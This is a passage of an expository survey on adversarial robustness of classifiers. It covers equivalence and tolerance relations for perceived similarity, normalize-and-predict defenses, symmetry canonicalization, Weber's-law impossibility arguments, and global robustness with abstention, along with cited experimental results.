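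### Sampling from the class before classifying

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that an ideal P would let anyone make an ordinary classifier h robust. Given an image x, a new classifier H draws an image z uniformly at random from [x] and outputs h(z). Let μ_P be the distribution of z when x comes from the data. If P is an equivalence relation, the true labels are consistent with it, and h mislabels an image drawn from μ_P with probability at most e, then the adversarial risk of H is at most e.

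The proof has four steps:

1. An attacker replaces x with some x′ in [x], and H draws z uniformly from [x′].
2. Because P is an equivalence relation, [x′] = [x]. The image z therefore has the same distribution as it would have without the attack, and the attacker's choice of x′ has no effect.
3. Because the true labels are consistent with P, c(z) = c(x). So H errs exactly when h mislabels z.
4. Averaged over x, the probability of this is the ordinary error rate of h on μ_P, which is at most e.

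With ε-balls, step 2 fails because the balls around x and x′ only partly overlap. Randomized smoothing, a related method that adds noise to the input, has to bound the difference between the noise distributions around x and x′ instead.

The paper's printed formula for μ_P adds up the probability of the images in a class but mistakenly doesn't divide by the size of the class, so the result is not in general a probability distribution. The proof uses the correct version, in which x is drawn from the data and z uniformly from [x].

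The guarantee is probabilistic. If h labels 90% of a class correctly, an attacker who can search the class will find a member that h gets wrong, but H errs with probability 10% on every member. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, with a fresh draw each time, still has about an 88% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. Similarly, the probability that H outputs a target t is the share of [x] that h labels t, so H excludes t only if that share is zero.

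Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that modelling human perception is at least as hard as finding a robust model. This conclusion depends on training producing an h with a low error rate on μ_P, which the theorem assumes. The assumption seems reasonable because H only requires h to work on random members of the class, and Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise caused far fewer errors than smaller, deliberately chosen changes did.

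Drawing those random members can take a lot of computation. The simplest method generates random images until one satisfies P(x, x′) = 1. Suppose the 256 grey levels are split into 64 bands of four, and two 784-pixel images are equivalent when each pixel falls in the same band in both. A random image is then equivalent to x with probability (1/64)^784, or about 10^−1416. For this relation, it is easy to draw a member directly by picking a random level within each pixel's band. There might be no such shortcut for a realistic model of perception.

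For the general case, Mahloujifar and colleagues use a result from 2000 by Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank. They treat the members of [x] as solutions to a problem, with P as the program that checks a proposed solution. An *NP oracle* is a hypothetical subroutine that instantly solves any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With an NP oracle, a program can draw a uniformly random member of [x] in polynomial time. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, can replace the oracle, but its running time can grow exponentially on hard formulas. The theorem therefore shows that an ideal P contains enough information for robust classification, but it doesn't provide a practical way to extract that information.

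### A patch in a fixed corner

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the method with a standard ResNet-50 network on ImageNette, a set of photographs with ten labels, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker could change anything inside a 40 × 40 square in the upper left corner, about 3% of the image. Two images are then equivalent if they agree everywhere outside the square, and drawing a random member of an equivalence class only requires filling the square with random pixels.

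Without an attack, the network classified 99.64% of images correctly. The patch attack cut this to 1.94%. With sampling, accuracy under attack was 99.51%, which is 0.13 percentage points lower than without an attack.

A 40 × 40 patch with arbitrary contents is plainly visible, so this relation is not P. The experiment shows that the mechanism works for a relation that someone can write down and sample from, but it gives no evidence about whether anyone can do the same for perceived similarity.

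The square's position must also be fixed for similarity to be an equivalence relation. If the attacker can place the square anywhere, two images are similar when they differ only inside one such square. This relation is not transitive, because two successive changes can affect two different squares. Allowing any number of changes would restore transitivity, but then an attacker could repaint the whole image one square at a time. Every image would be equivalent to every other, and only a classifier with a constant output would be robust.

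### Normal forms and relational adversaries

A classifier can use the same member of the class every time instead of drawing one at random. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah et al., 2020) developed this idea for computer programs under the name *normalize-and-predict*. Its similarity relation comes from a list of transformations that change a program's text but not what it does, such as rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop.

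Let R be the set of pairs (x, z) such that one transformation turns x into z. A *relational adversary* can apply any number of these transformations in a row. The inputs form a graph with an arrow from x to z for each pair in R. If we ignore the arrows' directions, the graph splits into connected components. Being in the same component is the smallest equivalence relation that contains R.

A classifier is robust at every member of a component exactly when it gives them all the same label. If it does, the adversary can't change the label, because no transformation leads out of the component. If two members have different labels, then two neighbours on any path between them also have different labels, and the adversary can turn one neighbour into the other.

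In normalize-and-predict, the designer picks one member of each component as the normal form N(x) of every input x in that component. The designer then trains a classifier f on the normal forms of the training inputs, and at test time the system outputs f(N(x)). All members of a component have the same normal form, so the system is untargeted robust at every input, even if f is inaccurate.

The remaining question is accuracy. Let μ(x) be the probability of input x, and let η(x, l) be the probability that its true label is l. The best that a classifier can do with one label per component is to choose the most common label in each, which gives an accuracy of

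Σ_C max_l Σ_{x ∈ C} μ(x) · η(x, l),

where C runs over the components. If every component has a single true label, this is 100%. If a component mixes labels, the classifier must get some of its members wrong.

Suppose a malware detector has only four possible inputs, a, b, c and d. An attacker can turn a into b and back by swapping one pair of interchangeable library calls, and c into d and back by swapping another pair.

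| Program | Share of inputs | True label |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | benign |
| b | 0.05 | malicious |
| c | 0.40 | malicious |
| d | 0.20 | malicious |

The components are {a, b} and {c, d}. A detector that labels all four programs correctly is 100% accurate without an attack. Under attack, it is right only on c and d, which make up 60% of inputs, because an attacker can turn a into b or b into a. Normalize-and-predict labels {a, b} benign and {c, d} malicious. It is always wrong on b, and its accuracy is 95% with or without an attack.

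Adding a transformation that turns b into c puts all four programs in one component, where the most common label is "malicious", and the best accuracy falls to 65%. Wang and colleagues prove that enlarging R in this way never raises the optimal accuracy, and that it lowers the accuracy whenever it joins two components with different most common labels.

The example also shows that the most accurate labeling may not be robust in the targeted sense. With the original two components, the most accurate choice labels b "benign", which is the mistake a malware detector most needs to avoid. To exclude "benign" on every program equivalent to a malicious one, the designer has to label {a, b} malicious. This labels b correctly but raises a false alarm on a, and accuracy drops from 95% to 65%. Normalization guarantees that each component has one label, but the designer still has to choose that label.

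### Transformations that work in only one direction

Connected components can also be larger than they need to be. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an attacker can turn an input x into either z₁ or z₂, but can't change z₁ or z₂. The probabilities are 0.02 for x and 0.49 each for z₁ and z₂, which have different true labels. A classifier that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly therefore has 98% accuracy under attack. But all three inputs are in one component, so normalize-and-predict gives them the same label. Its accuracy is at most 51%, or at most 49% if x has a third label.

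A later version of the work, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022), avoids this loss by putting two inputs in the same class only if the attacker can turn each into the other. This is also an equivalence relation, the largest one that uses only changes the attacker can make. In the example, it puts x, z₁ and z₂ in separate classes.

Wang and colleagues prove that normalizing over these smaller classes never lowers the best achievable accuracy under attack. An attacker who starts from any member of a class can reach all the others, so a classifier that assigns two labels within one class is not robust at any member. Replacing the two labels with either one therefore can't lower its accuracy under attack.

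However, normalization alone no longer guarantees robustness, because the attacker can still turn x into z₁. Wang and colleagues therefore normalize over the reversible transformations and handle the rest with *adversarial training*, which trains the classifier on attacked inputs.

Normalization can also make a simple model sufficient. In one of their examples, an input has five yes-or-no features, x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and an attacker can swap x₁ for x₁′ or use both. The true label is 1 if the input contains x₂ and x₃, or x₂ and at least one of x₁ and x₁′, or x₃, x₄ and at least one of x₁ and x₁′. No linear classifier gets every input right, because it would have to give x₁′ a larger weight than x₄ to accept {x₁′, x₂} but reject {x₂, x₄}, and a smaller weight than x₄ to accept {x₁, x₃, x₄} but reject {x₁, x₁′, x₃}. If the normal form merges x₁ and x₁′ into one feature, a linear classifier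 with a threshold of 1 gets every input right, using weights of 0.4 for the merged feature and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 for x₂, x₃ and x₄.

### Results on source code and malware

The main experiment tests *authorship attribution*, identifying who wrote a program. Wang and colleagues used 1,632 C++ files by 204 authors, who each solved the same eight programming problems. They trained on seven problems, tested on the eighth, and averaged over the eight splits. The attacker rewrote each test file to make the classifier name the wrong author, choosing from 42 kinds of transformation.

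Finding an exact normal form could mean listing every variant of a program, and the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of transformations. Wang and colleagues use a shortcut called FastNorm, which counts 16 features of the text, such as "for" loops and C-style print statements, and applies transformations that lower the total until no transformation lowers it further. Each step lowers the total by at least one, so the procedure always stops. FastNorm covers 35 of the 42 transformations. It leaves out renaming functions and variables because removing an author's choice of names could hide who wrote the program.

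The table shows the percentage of files that each classifier attributed to the right author. Wang and colleagues tried to protect two kinds of model, random forests and LSTMs (a type of neural network for sequences). In the second row, the attacker uses the 35 transformations and plans each move by checking its effect after normalization. In the third row, the attacker can use all 42.

| Test files | Random forest | Normalized random forest | LSTM | Adversarially trained LSTM | Normalized LSTM |
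|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.4 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Attacked, 35 transformations | 13.2 | 70.5 | 21.1 | 30.8 | 71.2 |
| Attacked, all 42 | 1.0 | 37.3 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 49.9 |

Normalization lowered accuracy on unchanged files by 9.7 percentage points for the LSTM and 14.3 for the random forest. We would expect such a drop from the formula for optimal accuracy. Normalization erases evidence of who wrote a program, such as a preference for "for" loops, so programs by different authors become harder to tell apart.

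An exact normal form would make the first two rows equal for the normalized models, because the attacker would never leave the equivalence class. Instead, the LSTM lost 7.5 points and the random forest 5.6. FastNorm can stop at different forms for two equivalent programs, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. The experiment therefore measures how well an approximation to exact normalization resists one particular attack.

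Normalizing the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Adversarial training took more than 20 days, even with a weakened attack in the training loop, and did much worse, perhaps partly because the attack was weak. A stronger attack might narrow the gap, but Wang and colleagues prove that finding a relational adversary's worst attack is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems.

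Their second experiment had a natural target, the label "benign". The detector's input recorded only which of 22,761 library functions a Windows program called. An attacker could reversibly replace a call with an equivalent one. They could also irreversibly add calls that do nothing useful. Wang and colleagues identified nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions, merged each group into a single feature, and used adversarial training against the added calls.

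This detector labelled 5.0% of unmodified malware as benign, and 5.5% under attack. With adversarial training alone, the rate rose from 5.8% to 27.9% under attack, and with no defence from 6.2% to 100%. Because the features in each group are merged, substitutions within a group cannot, by construction, change the detector's output. For added calls, the 5.5% shows only that the tested attacks rarely succeeded. This detector also raised false alarms on 11.9% of benign programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended one.

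### Symmetry groups

Rotations, reflections and reorderings also produce equivalence relations. A *group* of transformations contains the identity (doing nothing), an inverse for each transformation, and the combination of any two. The *orbit* of x is the set of inputs that the group can turn x into. Being in the same orbit is reflexive because of the identity, symmetric because of the inverses and transitive because of the combinations, so the orbits are equivalence classes. A classifier is *invariant* under the group if it gives all inputs in the same orbit the same label.

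Transformations of limited size usually don't form a group. Rotations of at most 10° don't, for example, because two of them can add up to 20°. Allowing any number of them in sequence produces every rotation, which may make inputs with different labels count as similar. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann point out in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) that ignoring rotation may make sense when marking cell nuclei in an image but not when reading handwritten digits, since it makes a 6 the same as a 9. The orbit of a 6 then contains images with different true labels, and no invariant classifier can classify them all correctly.

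When the group does fit the task, there are three common ways to make a classifier invariant. The designer can build the symmetry into the network's layers, average the outputs over all transformed versions of an input, or replace each input with a single normal form chosen for its orbit. The last method, called *canonicalization*, works with any existing classifier and processes only one version of each input.

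*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies canonicalization to image classifiers without retraining them. The method searches over rotations, scalings and shears for the version of the image with the best numerical score for resemblance to the training data, then classifies that version. On a benchmark of rotated objects, a ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of images correctly by itself, 54.9% with its outputs averaged over 16 rotations, and 60.7% with this method. Most of the gain depended on the choice of score, since one that used only the network's logits raised accuracy to just 48.3%.

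These gains in accuracy come without a guarantee of invariance. The search is approximate, and several versions of an image can tie for the best score, so two rotations of one photograph may end up with different normal forms. An exactly invariant classifier would be equally accurate on original and transformed images, but on handwritten digits the search method's accuracy was 95.1% on the originals and 89.8% on the transformed images. On a dataset of 3D shapes, a network with rotation built into its layers scored 87.8% on both original and rotated shapes, while the search method scored 60.6% and 59.6%.

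Transforming every input also lowers accuracy on images that were already upright. Lindner and colleagues reduce this loss with a gate that leaves an image unchanged if its score is already good enough. With the gate, the classifier is no longer guaranteed to be invariant, even if the search is perfect, because two rotations of the same object can both pass through unchanged and may get different labels.

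### Which normal form to choose

Any member of a class can serve as its normal form for robustness within the class, but some choices are much better for learning. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, compare choices by the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover all the inputs the classifier has to handle. A smaller number gives a better bound on the gap between training error and test error. Covering the normal forms never takes more balls than covering the original inputs, and never fewer than covering the set of orbits.

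Sverdlov and colleagues call a normal form *optimal* if it reaches the lower limit and *poor* if it reaches the upper one. For example, let the inputs be real numbers, with t equivalent to −t. The normal form |t| is optimal. For a suitable set of inputs, the normal form that sends t to |t| when |t| is above 1/2 and to −|t| otherwise is poor. It sends 0.49 to −0.49 and 0.51 to 0.51, so inputs that are 0.02 apart have normal forms 1.00 apart.

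The same thing happens with *point clouds*, which are unordered sets of points. A common normal form sorts the points by their first coordinate. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that the number of balls needed for the sorted clouds grows exponentially with the number of points, while the number needed for the orbits grows only polynomially. For 20 points in a unit square and ε = 1/4, their formulas give at least 2,097,152 balls for the sorted clouds and at most 1,771 for the orbits. Ordering the points along a *Hilbert curve*, a path that winds through the square and tends to keep nearby points together, also gives polynomial growth. These figures affect only an upper bound on the gap, so they don't prove that a classifier trained on sorted clouds will do worse.

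Jumps in the normal form also affect robustness to other changes. Suppose a cloud has points at (0.500, 0) and (0.501, 1). Moving the first point to (0.502, 0) reverses the sorted order, which changes both second coordinates in the network's input by 1. The system still ignores the order in which the points arrive, but a movement of 0.002 has caused a much larger change in the network's input. For some groups, including reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, no continuous normal form exists. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by making the normal form depend on the network as well as the input.

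### Symmetry combined with small changes

A classifier that respects an equivalence relation is protected only against changes within an equivalence class. A scanner may both reorder the points in a cloud and measure each one slightly wrongly, and the measurement error usually moves the cloud to a different orbit. Schuchardt and colleagues cover both changes by counting x′ as similar to x if some transformation g in the group brings x′ within distance ε of x. The definition assumes that the group preserves distances, as rotations and reorderings do. The relation is reflexive and symmetric but, like closeness under a norm, it is not transitive, because two distances of at most ε can add up to more than ε.

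This distance can be very hard to compute directly. For graphs, it is the smallest number of edges one must add or delete to make two graphs the same up to relabelling of their nodes, and deciding whether it is below a given limit is NP-hard. An invariant classifier removes the need to compute it. Suppose we have proved that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ordinary ε-ball around x. If F is invariant, then F(g·x′) = F(x′) = F(x) for every g in the group, so the same proof covers every transformed version of every input in the ball. For example, one certificate for an order-invariant classifier covers all of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 orderings of a 20-point cloud.

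Schuchardt and colleagues applied this to PointNet and DGCNN, two order-invariant networks that classify 3D shapes into 40 categories. With noise added to the inputs in a way that preserves the invariance, both networks were more than 80% accurate, and the certificates for DGCNN held at clearly larger distances. They note that the method requires knowing the task's symmetry in advance, and that a network that is invariant in theory may lose the property in practice, for example when software has to interpolate between pixels to rotate an image.

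It is less clear whether building in a symmetry also makes a network more resistant to small changes unrelated to that symmetry. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that it does, because the symmetry makes the network's response to its input smoother. They tested networks that had no adversarial training and whose layers respond predictably to rotation and scaling. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, a network made entirely of such layers was 73.01% accurate under a one-step attack and 64.96% accurate under a stronger, iterative one.

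Other designs with the same kinds of layers did badly. The accuracy of two of them fell below 15% under the one-step attack at larger changes, and to almost zero under the iterative attack. On images that already had blur, fog or other damage, attacks with changes of 0.01 reduced a standard network's average accuracy to 7.28%. Adding a rotation branch raised this to 13.59%, but adding both rotation and scale branches lowered it to 2.95%. The theoretical analysis by Wang, Uddin and colleagues also identifies changes that leave the orbit as the main remaining weakness. Surviving two attacks does not certify robustness, so these networks would need a separate proof for the ε-ball before the argument of Schuchardt and colleagues could extend that proof to whole orbits.

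## When perceived similarity is not transitive

Sampling from an equivalence class and mapping inputs to a normal form both depend on similarity being transitive, but perceived similarity may not be. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) analyzes robustness without transitivity, starting from a definition by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are *indiscriminable* to a person at a given time if the person cannot, at that time, come to know that they are distinct.

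Indiscriminability is reflexive and symmetric, but it need not be transitive. Someone may be unable to tell grey level 100 from 102, or 102 from 104, and still see that 100 and 104 differ. So indiscriminability is, in general, a tolerance relation. It also depends on the person and the moment, because two images that differ only in a corner are indiscriminable to a viewer who pays no attention to that corner.

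Kamberov calls another input a *Doppelgänger* of x if a person can't tell it from x, and calls it adversarial if a classifier gives the two different labels. In one example, the image classifier MobileNetV2 gives the labels "tabby" and "Persian" to two cat photographs that most people can't tell apart.

### Sharing every feature

Mahloujifar and colleagues held that "looks the same" is an equivalence relation because two images that look the same create the same mental picture. Suppose people perceive each image as a set of features. The disagreement comes from conflating being indiscriminable with having exactly the same features, which is always transitive. The supplement to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that indiscriminability is also transitive if inputs are indiscriminable exactly when they share all their features. The argument about mental pictures is valid under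 that condition, but it fails if two mental pictures can differ by less than a person can notice.

Philosophers disagree about whether perceived similarity is transitive. Kamberov's references include a 2008 paper by Charles Pelling on the non-transitivity of indiscriminability and a 2001 paper by Delia Graff, who argues that looking the same is transitive. The dispute matters less for robustness than it seems to, because an attack goes unnoticed if a person can't tell the altered image from the original, even if the two mental pictures differ. Indiscriminability is therefore the relation to use.

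Features can also describe a tolerance relation, if inputs count as similar when they share at least one feature. Suppose grey level 100 has feature a, level 102 has features a and b, and level 104 has feature b. Then 102 shares a feature with each of the others, but 100 and 104 share none. Every reflexive and symmetric relation can be described this way, because each pair of similar inputs can be given its own feature. Kamberov leaves open whether brains use anything like this.

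Kamberov points out that vision studies of *metamers*, physically different stimuli that look alike, assume that matching is transitive. For artificial networks, matching is transitive under one common test, which counts two inputs as indiscriminable if they produce identical activations in some layer. Identical activations in one layer produce identical activations in all later ones, so if x matches y and y matches z, all three match from some layer on. Kamberov takes this as a difference between networks and people. But under this test a network's activations must be exactly equal, while a person only has to fail to notice a difference. If the test allowed a small difference in activations, the network's relation would generally not be transitive either.

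### A worked example from Weber's law

The best-supported examples come from psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. According to *Weber's law*, the smallest difference that people notice is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. *Golyadkin's Torment* (Kamberov, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also cites William Preyer's 1875 experiments on pitch, in which the tones that people couldn't tell from a given tone filled an interval whose width depended on that tone.

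Suppose the inputs are brightnesses from 1 to 2 and the proportion is 0.1. Two brightnesses are then similar if the larger divided by the smaller is below 1.1. Brightness 1 is similar to 1.08, and 1.08 is similar to 1.16, but 1 is not similar to 1.16.

Eight steps link the two ends of the interval:

1 → 1.091 → 1.189 → 1.297 → 1.414 → 1.542 → 1.682 → 1.834 → 2

Each step multiplies the brightness by about 1.0905, which is too little to notice. Seven steps would not be enough, since 1.1^7 is only about 1.95. At most eight steps link any other two brightnesses in the interval.

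Suppose a classifier uses at least two labels on this interval. The chain argument behind the theorem of Izza and Marques-Silva applies here too. Along a chain between two brightnesses with different labels, the label must change at some step, and the classifier is not untargeted robust at either end of that step. Such a step is easy to find by repeated halving. If the ends of an eight-step chain have different labels, so do the ends of at least one of its halves, and three halvings lead to a single step.

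This is the *sorites* or heap paradox, which Kamberov traces to Eubulides of Miletus. Adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that adding any number of grains can't either. A person can decline to say where the heap begins, but a classifier that labels every input has to put the boundary somewhere.

Most inputs may still be far from that boundary. If a classifier labels everything below 1.5 "dim" and everything else "bright", it is untargeted robust except between 1.5/1.1 ≈ 1.364 and 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65. If all brightnesses are equally likely, an attacker limited to unnoticeable changes can succeed on at most 28.6% of inputs. But under an equivalence relation, one mislabelled input in every equivalence class makes untargeted robustness fail everywhere.

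### Counting the classes that chains create

The general result uses the *transitive closure* of the similarity relation, which relates two inputs whenever a finite chain of similar inputs links them. The closure is an equivalence relation even when similarity is not transitive. A classifier that never gives similar inputs different labels must give every input in a chain the same label, so it assigns one label to each equivalence class of the closure. Kamberov concludes that such a classifier using all m labels exists exactly when the closure has at least m equivalence classes. Since each class gets only one label, using all m labels requires at least m classes, and with that many classes one can distribute the labels among them.

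On the interval from 1 to 2 the closure has one class, so a classifier that is robust at every input must give them all the same label. If the inputs come only from the ranges 1 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2, no chain crosses the gap, because 1.6/1.4 is about 1.14, which is too large a ratio for two inputs to count as similar. There are then two classes, and a two-label classifier can be robust at every input, but only if its boundary lies in the gap. A classifier that uses three labels on these inputs can't be robust at all of them, however it is trained.

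Kamberov also counts the robust classifiers. With p classes and m labels, there are S(p, m), the *Stirling number of the second kind*, which is the number of ways to divide p things into m non-empty groups. Four classes and two labels give seven classifiers, or 14 if swapping the labels counts as a new classifier.

For images, the number of equivalence classes depends heavily on which inputs are allowed. Suppose digit images have 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, and nobody can see a change of one level in one pixel. Then at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 unnoticeable steps turn any image into any other. The transitive closure of this similarity relation therefore has one class, and no classifier that assigns more than one label is robust everywhere. Nearly all the images along such a chain of steps are mixtures that no one would write, so restricting the inputs to real digits might break the chains.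 But that requires an exact description of the real digits, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, remark that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally does not exist.

### Accuracy and unnoticeable errors

If indiscriminable inputs always have the same true label, a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly robust to unnoticeable changes. Kamberov calls a classifier *hypersensitive* if every input it gets wrong has a Doppelgänger that it labels differently, and shows that classifiers close to perfect accuracy have this weakness. Suppose that spam consists of ten equivalence classes, each making up 10% of it. A filter that catches more than 90% of spam can't miss a whole class, so every spam email it misses has an equivalent that it catches. Above 90%, the only fully robust filter is one that catches all spam, so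 there is no trade-off between full robustness and accuracy.

The threshold depends on the probability of each neighbourhood of similar inputs. If the smallest neighbourhood has a billionth of its label's probability, the theorem applies only to classifiers that misclassify less than a billionth of the inputs with that label. For photographs, all real classifiers may be far less accurate than this.

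At lower accuracy, reducing the error rate can increase the share of inputs that are both misclassified and similar to a correctly classified input. In one of Kamberov's examples, the inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, the true boundary is at 0, and Weber's law applies separately to positive and negative numbers. The proportion is again 0.1. Moving a classifier's boundary from 2 to 0.74 cuts its error rate from 49.8% to 35.3% but raises this share from 0.3% to 2.3%. Moving the boundary further towards 0 reduces both.

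### What a targeted property can still exclude

Unlike untargeted robustness, targeted robustness can hold everywhere on the interval from 1 to 2. Suppose a classifier assigns A to brightnesses below 1.3, B from 1.3 up to 1.6, and C from 1.6 upwards. The brightest A and the dimmest C differ by a factor of about 1.6/1.3 ≈ 1.23, so no A input is similar to a C input. The classifier is therefore targeted robust against C at every A input, and against A at every C input. It is not untargeted robust near the two boundaries, and these regions cover more than half of the interval.

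The B inputs act as a buffer. They only need to span a factor of 1.1, so B could end at 1.43 and the guarantee would still hold.

An engineer who replaces similarity with its transitive closure to get an equivalence relation loses this guarantee, even though it holds for the original relation and may be important. All brightnesses then belong to one equivalence class, which contains inputs classified as A, B and C, so the classifier is not targeted robust against any of the three labels at any input.

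However, the closure is the right relation for some attackers. If a reviewer compares each new version of an image only with the previous one, an attacker can raise the brightness from 1 to 2 in eight unnoticed edits, and the label changes from A to B to C. Wang and colleagues' relational adversary has this power because it can apply any number of transformations in a row. If the reviewer always compares with the original, the attacker's edits can add up to only one unnoticeable change, and the targeted guarantee holds.

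### The same defect in ε-balls

Taking logarithms turns the brightness example into one about ε-balls. Two brightnesses have a ratio below 1.1 exactly when their natural logarithms differ by less than ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0953. Closeness under a norm is also a tolerance relation, a concept Kamberov credits to the mathematician Christopher Zeeman.

On a *connected* domain, one that does not fall into separate pieces, the transitive closure has a single equivalence class for every ε above zero. This gives the theorem that only constant classifiers are globally robust on real-valued inputs.

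Making ε smaller helps only if the inputs are discrete. Izza and Marques-Silva consider categorical features and measure distance by the number of features changed. If ε is below 1, no feature may change, so every classifier is trivially robust. Once ε reaches 1, the impossibility applies again, because one can turn any input into any other by changing one feature at a time.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reaches the same obstacle through topology. It proves that a classifier on a box of real-valued inputs is continuous only if it is constant. If a continuous classifier used several labels, the inputs for each label would form an open set, and these sets would split the box into disjoint pieces, which is impossible because the box is connected. The paper also shows that a robust approximation of a non-constant classifier may have to return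 several labels for some inputs.

### Restricting the claim to chosen inputs

One response is to claim local robustness only at particular inputs. The dim/bright classifier with its boundary at 1.5 is untargeted robust at 1.2 and at 1.8, and the impossibility result doesn't rule this out. If two chosen inputs have different labels, they must be more than 2ε apart for a classifier to be robust in the ε-balls around both, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and need both labels.

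Izza and Marques-Silva object that if we knew the inputs in advance, we would not need machine learning. That is a fair objection to treating checks on a test set as a guarantee for new inputs.

Robustness can also be required more broadly, on every input that the network classifies with enough confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. A network is *δ-globally robust* for a label if no allowed perturbation changes that label on any input where the gap is at least δ. They also define a targeted version, in which the network may, for example, classify a perturbed image of a dog as a cat but not as a truck.

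The paper's tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ that works. In one experiment, the perturbation blackened a 3 × 3 square at the centre of a digit image, and the forbidden change was in classification from 2 to 3. VHAGaR found the exact smallest δ within its three-hour limit. An existing verifier, Marabou, left a gap of 86.6 between its lower and upper bounds. The result covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so the smallest δ for real digits may be lower.

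### Refusing to answer near a boundary

A classifier can also have an extra output, ⊥, meaning "no answer". Leino and colleagues call such a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other either get the same label or include at least one that gets ⊥. An input labelled "cat" may be within ε of one that gets ⊥, which may in turn be within ε of one labelled "dog", but no input labelled "cat" may be within ε of one labelled "dog". The three-label brightness classifier satisfies the analogous condition if B means "no answer".

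One can get this property from an ordinary classifier by releasing a label only if the classifier is locally robust within ε/2 of the input. If two inputs within ε of each other both pass this check, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so both must have the same label as the midpoint.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) compares two properties based on confidence, measured as the probability the network assigns to its predicted label. The *asymmetric* property requires that if x has confidence above τ, every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. The *symmetric* property requires two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label only if both have confidence above τ. Suppose the network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a nearby image "cat" with 60%. With τ at 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric property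 but not the symmetric one. The symmetric property is enough if the system rejects every answer with confidence of 80% or less, because it would then reject "cat".

They use a one-dimensional classifier to show that the symmetric property can hold when the asymmetric property fails. The classifier gives one label to numbers from 0 upwards and another to negative numbers, and its confidence reaches 75% at about 1.1 on either side of 0. With ε = 1.5 and τ = 75%, the symmetric property holds because confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric property fails because a confident input at 1.1 is within 1.5 of −0.4, which has the other label.

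The symmetric property was also provable in more cases. Athavale and colleagues tested a CERN particle classifier with 80 hidden neurons and a wearable-device activity recogniser with 500, while the previous method had handled at most 15. They checked all pairs of inputs in a large box, with a two-hour limit.

| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result in 2 hours | proved in 58 s |
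| Particle classifier | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| Activity recogniser | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity recogniser | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result in 2 hours | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recogniser | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved in 2.5 s | proved in 7 s |

A proof at τ = 0.99 is useful only if the network reaches that confidence on most of the inputs it receives in practice. A classifier that rejects every input is globally robust, so a guarantee of this kind has to come with a rejection rate. On a connected domain, some labelled input lies close to a rejected one, so an attacker can cause a rejection with an unnoticeable change. Whether that is harmless depends on how rejections are handled. A human can look at a rejected medical scan, but a car approaching a traffic light still has to stop or drive on.

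### Allowing some labels to be confused

A classifier can keep answering near a boundary, instead of refusing, if confusion between the neighbouring labels is acceptable. The A, B, C classifier satisfies a global property that permits changes between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. If B ended at 1.43, the inputs similar to 1.36 would include all three labels. The classifier would still satisfy the global property but, as in the aircraft advisories example, it would not be affinity robust at 1.36.

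The permitted confusions can't form an equivalence relation here unless they include every pair of labels. If they formed one, it would divide the labels into groups, and by the chain argument every output on a connected domain would have to fall in the same group. A global guarantee that is neither trivial nor dependent on refusals therefore needs a non-transitive relation between labels, such as "next to".

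Leino and Fredrikson combine permitted confusions with refusals. Their networks refuse to answer when they can't certify the required property, and the table shows how often they refused on test images with ε = 0.141.

| Dataset | Required property | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | untargeted robustness | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | affinity sets with highway and river | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | the same, with the two crop labels also grouped | 15.1% |
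| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 robustness | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | untargeted robustness | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | affinity within superclasses | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 robustness | 56.2% |

Part of the improvement is automatic, since a weaker property is easier to certify. Training for the weaker property also seems to help. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for relaxed top-5 robustness achieved the standard guarantee, a certificate for a single label, on 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected.

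The EuroSAT results also suggest that the difficulty lies in images that fit more than one label. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the network trained for relaxed top-3 robustness certified 72% of those. Many of its certificates grouped "highway" with another label that fitted the picture, such as "annual crop" for a road through a field. On CIFAR-100, even the network with superclass affinity sets rejected about 60% of the images.

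## What stands in for perceived similarity, and how well it matches human judgement

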